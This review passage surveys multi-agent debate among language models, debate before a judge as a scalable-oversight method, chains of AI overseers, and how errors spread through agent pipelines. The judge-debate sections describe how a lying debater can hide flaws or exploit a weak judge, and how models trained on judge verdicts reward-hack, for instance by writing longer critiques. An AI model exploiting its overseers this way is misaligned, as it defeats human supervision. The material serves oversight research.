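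### How well the theorem fits

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the individual agents from round one to round five. For Qwen, this average changed by about one percentage point or less on four of the seven benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. But it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and by more than four points on each of the mathematics tests.

The record also begins after the first exchange, which seems to have lowered accuracy the most. A single Qwen agent was right on 81.4% of the arithmetic problems, but after one exchange the five agents averaged 54.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. These drops are too large to be the random movement the theorem describes. Reading other solutions may have confused the model, or longer replies may have hit the 512-token limit before reaching an answer.

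If agents do not favour the truth by themselves, the harness can be designed to steer them towards it. Choi and colleagues froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%. This works only when the correct answer is already known, as in the early self-correction experiments that stopped at the right answer. Two practical versions relied on the majority answer instead. One let an agent keep its answer if it matched the previous majority, and the other made agents adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. They averaged 75.2% and 75.8% after five rounds, well above ordinary debate but below the 76.9% achieved by voting without debate.

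### Debate with the other agents removed

A debating agent gets another attempt, a longer prompt and other agents' reasoning at once. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects. Ten copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers twice, and the final answer was the most common one. In the debate condition, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer.

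The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with large, awkward numbers, and a set of difficult MMLU questions on subjects such as college physics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text | Tokens per question, debate | Tokens per question, self-correction |
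|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
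| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. It also scored lower than unrelated text in five of the six, so the other agents' reasoning about the actual question was no more useful than reasoning about a different one. Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, and almost all the extra tokens were in the prompts. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's prompts grew from about 3,000 tokens per question to 16,000, while its output hardly changed.

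The large gains over a single answer probably owe much to the first prompt, which allowed at most four lines of reasoning, so any second attempt gave the model more room to work. When one Qwen agent had a larger token budget and instructions to check its work, it scored 66.7% on the MMLU questions, six points more than the debate, and used 619 tokens, about one twenty-eighth as many. The same agent reached only 43.5% on GSM-Hard, so the ten agents and their revisions did help there. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test a vote among 30 independent answers, which would have shown whether self-correction added anything beyond the extra attempts.

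Letting each agent read responses from two other agents instead of nine cut token use by more than half. Qwen's accuracy stayed about the same and was still below that of self-correction.

### Right answers abandoned

Ministral had the worst result in the table, on GSM-Hard, because its agents gave up correct answers. In the last exchange, they changed 70% of their right answers to wrong ones, up from 55.5% in the previous exchange, and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong answers. At those rates, the two-state model of revision predicts long-run accuracy of 13%, close to the 14.4% that individual agents averaged after the last round. Among 100 cases that self-correction got right and debate got wrong, at least one agent had started with the right answer in 96. A majority had started with it in 56, so an immediate vote would have succeeded in those cases.

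In the other combinations, between 7% and 21% of right answers became wrong in the last exchange, and between 8% and 19% of wrong answers were corrected. Qwen on GSM-Hard corrected far more than it got newly wrong. Debate improved its answers, but less than revising alone did.

An output limit can make such losses look worse than they are. When Bertalanič and Fortuna first ran the MMLU questions with a limit of 350 tokens per reply, Ministral scored 40.7% with debate and 67.0% with self-correction. Reading nine other solutions made the debating agents write longer replies, and in the last round the limit cut off 82% of replies before they gave an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens shrank the gap from 26 points to three.

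### Conformity and drift

Debate made Qwen's agents agree more without making them more accurate. On the MMLU questions, an average of 90% of them ended on the same answer, compared with 82% under self-correction, but their shared answer was correct less often. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, agreement reached 96.5%, and no group changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6% on this test, compared with 63.0% for self-correction.

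Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5% of agents conformed to the majority in their main experiments, but this figure appears to include agents that already held the majority answer. In a later test with a reasoning model, the figure reached 97.4%, although only 2.2% of the agents had changed their answers. The comparison with self-correction is better evidence of conformity.

The claim that voting after debate discards right answers is weaker still. In Llama's debates on the MMLU questions, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer 69% of the time, but the vote chose it only 45% of the time. The gap was even larger under self-correction, where the figures were 89% and 48%. With ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often be right by luck. Debate mainly made it less likely that any agent had the right answer.

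Agents that act as judges show a similar pattern. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), language models debated their assessments of other models' answers. Known biases that the judges shared grew significantly in the first round of debate and showed little sign of shrinking in later rounds, even as the judges moved towards agreement.

A long debate can also drift from the problem, as agents respond to the latest messages instead of the original question. Du and colleagues noticed that in longer debates their models focused mostly on the most recent responses, and suggested summarising the earlier ones. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell steadily over five rounds. Drift might explain this, but conformity would produce the same decline. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to read the debates and mark where the agents began to answer a different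 question.

### When a minority is right

Debate has the most to offer when some agents know the answer and the vote misses it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call the share of such questions the recoverable headroom, H. They write the gain of debate over an immediate vote as

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

Here R is the share of the headroom that debate recovers. N is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of these that debate gets right. V is the share of questions on which the vote is already right, and L is the share of these that debate makes wrong.

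Suppose that out of 100 questions, the majority vote is right on 70, only a minority of agents is right on 15, and no agent is right on the other 15. If debate corrects the vote on six of the questions where a minority was right and one that no agent had right, but changes four of the majority's right answers to wrong ones, it gains three points. If it changes eight to wrong ones, it loses one point. When the vote is already right 99% of the time, as it was for Qwen in arithmetic, debate can gain at most one point but could lose many more.

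Zhao and colleagues compared debate among four agents with a vote among 20 independent answers, which they treated as using equal amounts of computation. Average accuracy over eight sets of questions was 74.8% for debate and 71.6% for voting with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of the difference with Qwen came from a set of 60 questions on moral judgement, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Debate's average lead with Qwen over the other seven sets was 0.8 points. Voting was more accurate than debate on the MATH500 problems with both models.

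In a further experiment, the final answer came from a vote followed by a judge model, a step that could have produced the gain without any debate. To check, the researchers applied the same step to the agents' first answers. Accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5%, compared with 78.5% when the step followed three rounds of debate, so the debate itself added about two percentage points.

Debate also reduced the variety of answers it depended on. In one group of four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, at least one agent started with the right answer on 84% of 300 questions, and the group's vote was right on 72%. After five rounds, both figures were 76%. The vote had gained four of a possible 12 percentage points, and no agent had the right answer to the remaining 24% of questions.

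### Whether agents can judge an argument

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption that agents only count answers. They took saved debates that contained both right and wrong answers and varied only what one agent read. They removed every stated answer from the other agents' reasoning, so the agent had no answers to count. Correct reasoning still moved the agent further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length, with both models and on both benchmarks tested. Real agents can therefore depart from the martingale by moving towards the right answer.

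In the same tests, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. This shows that agents are easy to persuade, but it is less telling than the first result because three messages supporting a wrong answer might have moved them just as far.

Other theories allow for such judgement from the start. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds to the model of Choi and colleagues a private critique by each agent of what it has read. If training makes that critique favour the truth, expected accuracy rises from round to round. Hu and colleagues (2025) treat debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the answers. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues assume that the first answers include a correct one, and prove that under further conditions debate can beat the initial majority.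 These results don't contradict the martingale theorem, which applies only when nothing favours the truth.

### Confidence and varied first answers

Debate can favour correct answers by giving more weight to more confident agents, provided agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and agents report an average confidence of 8 out of 10 when right and 5 when wrong. Right answers then carry 4.8/6.8, or 71%, of the total weight, which raises each agent's chance of being right. The confidence reported by untrained models helps little. In the first round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's GSM-Hard experiment, Qwen reported an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100 when it was right and 97.6 when it was wrong.

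Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, therefore used reinforcement learning to train agents to report high confidence only when they were right and to consider one another's confidence. They also generated ten starting answers and chose the five that differed most from one another. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives unweighted averages over six benchmarks.

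| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate from varied answers, trained to pick the best answer | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate from varied answers, trained to use confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

With varied answers alone, debate beat the vote by about a point or less, even though it started from ten responses and the vote counted five. The full method beat the vote by about two points, but its agents were trained and the voting agents were not. The last two rows are a fairer test of the confidence signal because the agents in both had extra training. The signal added two points for Qwen and about one for Llama.

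Zhu and colleagues also found that debate tended to help more on harder benchmarks, where first answers varied more. Across individual questions, however, the variety of first answers barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

### Different models in one debate

Mixing different models produces more varied answers than using copies of one model, and Tillmann reports that in some studies this was the main source of improvement. Mixing also brings weaker models into the group. In small tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, five Qwen and five Llama agents scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard after debating, while ten Qwen agents scored 58.8%. Five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0%, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% when each model debated only copies of itself. On the MMLU questions, the Llama and Ministral mix did worse than Ministral alone. Each mixed team had a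 single run on 100 questions per test, so these results mainly show that the effect of mixing depends on the models and the task.

Giving copies of one model different roles has also had mixed results. When Choi and colleagues told Qwen agents to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other professionals, the agents scored 84.2% on medical questions after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting. On GSM8K, a similar group that included a mathematician and a lawyer scored 80.3% after debating and 93.7% by voting.

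### Reasoning models and newer systems

Reasoning models change their answers less often in debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 100 questions from each of their benchmarks. On MMLU, debate reached 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for a vote among the first answers and 87% for self-correction. That gain of four questions over the vote took almost 15 times as many tokens as a single answer. On GSM-Hard, debate reached 72%, one point below the initial vote.

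A model's generation may affect how much debate helps more than its size does. Zhao and colleagues found that debate had almost no advantage over voting for Qwen2.5-3B, but kept a steady lead across rounds for the slightly larger Qwen3-4B. Debate also improved GPT-4.1's answers on competition mathematics, as described earlier. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect conformity to persist in frontier models, but the largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. None of these comparisons included a frontier model released in 2026. The losses measured in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters don't predict how debate would perform in those models, but they are a reason to test it against a vote.

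## Debate before a judge

In debate before a judge, two agents argue for opposing answers so that a judge who knows less than they do can decide which to believe, whereas the agents in the previous section debate to reach a shared answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. This kind of debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check alone. The verdict often serves as a reward in training, so models can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

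### One path down a tree of claims

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents answer a question, possibly with the same answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, agents trained against each other should learn to win by being honest.

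In one of the paper's examples, two agents debate where a traveller should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service only takes two weeks. A full comparison would also cover weather, beaches and much else, but the judge only has to settle the last disputed point, because each agent has chosen its strongest reply at every turn.

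Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how this saves work. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating, and Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Alice has to divide the total between two halves, and gives four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second.
2. Alice divides the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
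3. Alice divides the two into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second.
4. Alice now has to name a prime, and picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge has checked four sums and one number. For a count up to about a million, 20 sums and one number would be enough. The method works because a lie about the total requires a lie about at least one of the two halves that add up to it.

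Irving and colleagues also proved that, with perfect play, a judge whose working time grows polynomially with the size of the problem can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If a single agent submits an answer with supporting evidence, the same judge can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

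Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. Given six random pixels instead, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns revealing six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading selection of evidence but not false statements.

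### Where errors enter

The judge may get the last question wrong, and a lying debater can make this more likely by choosing where the debate ends. In a count of primes up to 128, Alice could put her error at 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. A judge who is right about the other 127 numbers but wrong about 91 would give the wrong verdict every time Alice did this. A judge's accuracy on random questions can therefore be much higher than its accuracy on questions a debater has picked.

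Bob may also overlook the false step. Once he disputes the wrong half, the rest of the debate concerns true claims and Alice wins. If Bob chooses correctly 99% of the time at each of 20 splits, and the errors are independent, he has an 82% chance of reaching the false step. Debaters that are copies of one model may miss the same step, and then nobody disputes it.

In the hardest case, both debaters know that an argument is flawed but neither can find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims the number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it is not, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and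 claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but can only guess which. If every range splits into ten and the debate goes down six levels, at most two of the million final ranges contain a factor.

A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody has found a flaw will accept Alice's, but rejecting all such arguments would also mean rejecting honest ones, because a correct argument with many hard steps looks the same as one with a hidden flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could judge, but they then lose the advantage of developing only the disputed branch.

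### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the single path, but Bob now only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains a reward for having named the right direction and loses one for the wrong direction.
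4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that subclaim.
5. At the lowest level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, so Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice gains only if she picks a subclaim for which that estimate is badly wrong. The one she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, Bob is off by about one point, and she gains almost nothing from a false subclaim she cannot locate.

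The same freedom could let a dishonest Bob defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims. The protocol guards against this with a stability condition, which requires that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Here ρ is a fixed number that should be small. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the result. An argument from many studies can be far more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

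When Alice cannot find a stable way to break up a true claim, she loses, so the protocol rejects some true answers. It does not accept false ones, because an honest Bob still wins on average. However, the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims at each level. It contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a version from July 2026 corrects this.

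*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob wins if he shows that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by a formula. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable are not, so a random pick exposes her at least a quarter of the time. Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 290 repeated debates would catch a lie 99% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything instead could mean reading nearly a million items.

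This guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one holds only on average. Both proofs define the human's final judgement as correct, so neither protects against a judge who can be fooled.

### Experiments with judges

Early experiments often used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the text was hidden, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Some of debate's early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

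Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Many studies made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and the climate more accurately after a consultant had argued for the right answer, and much less accurately after one had argued for the wrong answer. Debate can look better than consultancy simply because the judge in a debate always hears someone defend the right answer.

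Elasky and colleagues used a fairer baseline. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions.

Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, although one of those gains shrank to seven points under a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20b,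 the share of correct verdicts that showed independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, these conditions are a plausible but unproven explanation.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

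| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Humans, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of humans, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human judges improved by 16 points but ended less than eight points above the 50% expected by chance with two options. Debate corrected some wrong answers but left more than two in five judges with the wrong one. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues also state that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise they measured, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

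A weak judge may do better if the debaters can concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The judge was right 49.2% of the time when both models had to defend their first answers, and 62.1% when they looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answer. As in cooperative debate, the debaters then do much of the judge's work. The method assumes that both are trying to find the truth, so it offers little protection against a model that isn't.

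### More rounds, and training on the verdict

Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from extra rounds of debate. Where debate helped, one good objection gave the judge something to check, and the verdict after the critic's first message matched the verdict after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

Debate rounds may matter more when the judge's verdict serves as a reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the rewards it gave kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge remained about as good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

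Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The larger benefit of debate was that accuracy did not collapse after the peak, since without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver give a rebuttal compensated for this.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also cut off explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to such exploitation unless designers restrict the players.

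### Chains of overseers

Debate might let people supervise a model somewhat more capable than themselves. To supervise much more capable systems, developers could have each trusted model oversee a stronger successor, and repeat the process. If each step of oversight succeeds with probability q and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability qⁿ, which is about 0.59 for five steps with q = 0.9.

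A longer chain can still be safer, because each overseer then faces a smaller gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this trade-off with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a particular oversight task is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

q = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Suppose the final model is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, each side's skill at the task rises one point for every point of general capability, and an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. The formula then gives these results.

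| Links | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 7 | 97% | 83% |
| 20 | 99% | 76% |

Adding links helps up to seven, because the smaller gaps more than make up for the extra chances to fail. If the overseer has no advantage over an equal opponent, a single link is best, and in this example it would hold about once in a thousand attempts.

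Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from games between language models available in early 2025. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters, which favours oversight. On BoolQ, neither skill changed much with capability. With a 400-point gap in general capability and the best number of links, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate. It was 13.5% for a game of hidden identities, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The debate figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time.

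The researchers measured single links and multiplied the results, without running a whole chain. They warn that dependence between links could make errors compound or partly cancel. In any chain, success is more likely when failures coincide and less likely when they never do, so five links that each hold 90% of the time could all hold anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time.

Those limits assume that every link is 90% reliable, which is doubtful for the later ones. Each measured overseer was an ordinary model told to do its best, but an overseer in a real chain is produced by the previous link and may carry faults that its own overseer missed. If such faults lowered reliability by five points per link, from 90% at the first to 70% at the fifth, the whole chain would work 32% of the time instead of 59%.

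## How an early error spreads through plans and chains of agents

Most agents work from material that an earlier step produced, so they can inherit its errors, as when one overseer passes a fault on to the next. In a plan-act-replan loop, this material includes the plan, the results of past actions and the agent's notes. How much harm an early error does depends on whether a later step reveals it, whether the agent can undo it, and whether the agent can still find the right information.

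Suppose a user asks an agent to add the median function to a program and to make it skip missing values.

| Early error | Does a later step reveal it? | Can the agent undo it? | Can it still find the right information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the function in the wrong file | Yes, because the program can't find the function | Yes | Yes, in the program's other files |
| Leaves missing values out of the plan | No, if it writes its tests from the plan | Yes | Yes, in the user's request |
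| Copies a figure wrongly from a long document into its notes | Probably not | Yes | Only if it opens the document again |
| Overwrites the only copy of a data file | Perhaps, when a later step needs the data | No | No |

An agent usually replans when a result contradicts its plan. Putting a function in the wrong file produces such a result, but forgetting a requirement does not. In that case every step succeeds, and the agent completes the wrong task without replanning.

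### Checking a plan before acting

An agent has to catch irreversible errors before it acts, by checking the plan. In formal planning, a program can check a plan exactly. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. To put block A on block B, for example, a robot arm must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top. The program starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the goal holds. Such a verifier is sound, meaning it never accepts a plan that fails under the formal rules.

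Without such a verifier, the model has to check its own plan. Models can review some kinds of work well, as Stav and colleagues found with logic puzzles. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the models often failed at planning. Working alone, they completed an average of 57% of the tasks in PlanCraft, a benchmark based on crafting objects in Minecraft.

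Even a sound verifier checks plans only against its formal description of the world. If the description omits that a robot arm sometimes drops blocks, the verifier will accept plans that fail in practice. The agent then has to detect the dropped block and replan from the actual state rather than the predicted one.

### Keeping the original problem in view

A staged pipeline is a chain of agents that each do one part of a job. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted an error in the first stage of such a pipeline and varied how many later stages could read the original problem.

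The pipeline solved 120 problems from GSM-Hard in four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the result and format the answer. In its strict form, each later stage received only the previous stage's output. The planted error was a bogus step followed by a wrong answer.

| Model | One direct answer | Strict pipeline, no planted error | Strict pipeline, planted error | Planted error, later stages see the problem |
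|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Most of the recovery came from showing the problem to the stage that received the faulty message. For Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy from 21% to 53% and added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used about 920 per question. Accuracy was only 19% when all the problem's words were replaced with blanks, so the gain came from the problem's content.

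Part of the gain was unrelated to the planted error. Even without one, seeing the problem raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57% to 87%, because the strict pipeline had withheld information that the later stages needed. Only Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 gained clearly more with the error than without it, though all four models did in a three-stage version of the pipeline.

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, an agent that checks the work for errors. An inspector that could read the problem beat one that couldn't by 36 to 61 percentage points. With the two Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't read the problem did not change the outcome of any question. In pipelines with no planted error, this inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19 points and Llama's by 13.

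Giving each stage the outputs of all earlier stages did not improve recovery either, because those outputs included the planted error. An agent that replans from its own record can likewise build on an earlier error, and it also tends to repeat mistakes in its context. It is safer for the agent to start by rereading the user's request.

The experiment tested small open models with thinking mode off, and it used one kind of planted error and problems short enough to fit in every prompt. A later stage can't simply reread a thousand-page archive, so someone has to decide which parts to pass on.

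### A wrong figure becomes a conclusion

An error can also become harder to see as agents build on it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give the example of a researcher agent that reports a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses this figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and a writer agent attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent that doesn't have the source documents finds the report well reasoned.

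The experiments planted 346 such errors in the researcher's output on 140 questions about company filings. The errors changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. At first, all four agents ran on GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o, working without the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared figures with reference values detected 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report. Both methods missed the same 23.7% of the errors in the final report.

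A separate experiment ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash and varied where the program checked the figures.

| Procedure | Planted errors that survived | Reports with no planted error | Internal consistency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| A check at every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than the method, but their comparison also varied whether errors could be fixed after a check. Checks at handoffs sent corrections to the next agent. No agent came after the final check to fix the errors it reported, so it had almost no way to reduce error survival, however many errors it caught. A fair test of timing would let the final check send the report back for revision.

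The checks also compared figures with reference values that a working system may not have. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the wrong number disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the correct one. These gaps help to explain the lower consistency scores, which did not measure whether the figures were true.

### What the escape rates measure

The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. Singh and Pawar treat these as the chances that an error escapes at each stage, and multiply them to predict how many survive:

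0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This 10.6% differs from the 23.7% that went undetected, but the two figures come from different experiments. The 23.7% is for the pipeline without checks at handoffs and may include errors that the writer left out of the report.

The product does not fit the paper's own experiment either. Together, the three checks caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the predicted share. The checks mostly caught the same errors. The first caught 75.4%, and the other two added only 1.5 percentage points, as happens when verifiers tend to miss the same things. Only 16.2% of the errors survived to the final report, so some that passed every check must have dropped out of the text before then.

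The rates also seem to count errors that were no longer in the text. The last check caught 10.7% of the 346 planted errors, but only 24.6% of the 346 were still present when it ran, so it caught roughly 43% of the errors it could have found. The corresponding figure for the second check is about 74%. The 89.3% escape rate greatly overstates how hard it is to find an error in finished prose. The fall in GPT-4o's detection from 72% to 51% is better evidence that errors become harder to see, though the effect is smaller.

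The first handoff is still a good place for a check. A figure in the researcher's notes has the same form as in the filing, so a program can compare the two directly.

### Chains in which errors shrink

Longer chains don't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. Across 250 three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

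Agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims tracked from one answer to the next and made 7.3% worse. But they deleted claims or wrongly changed sound ones in 15.2% of cases, so part of the improvement came from saying less.

A larger problem is that the order of the models seems to have been fixed. Jamshidi and colleagues report averages for each model that match those for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. The lower score at the end may therefore reflect Llama's writing style rather than any correction. Rotating the models through the positions would separate the two explanations.

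### A contagion model for groups that keep talking

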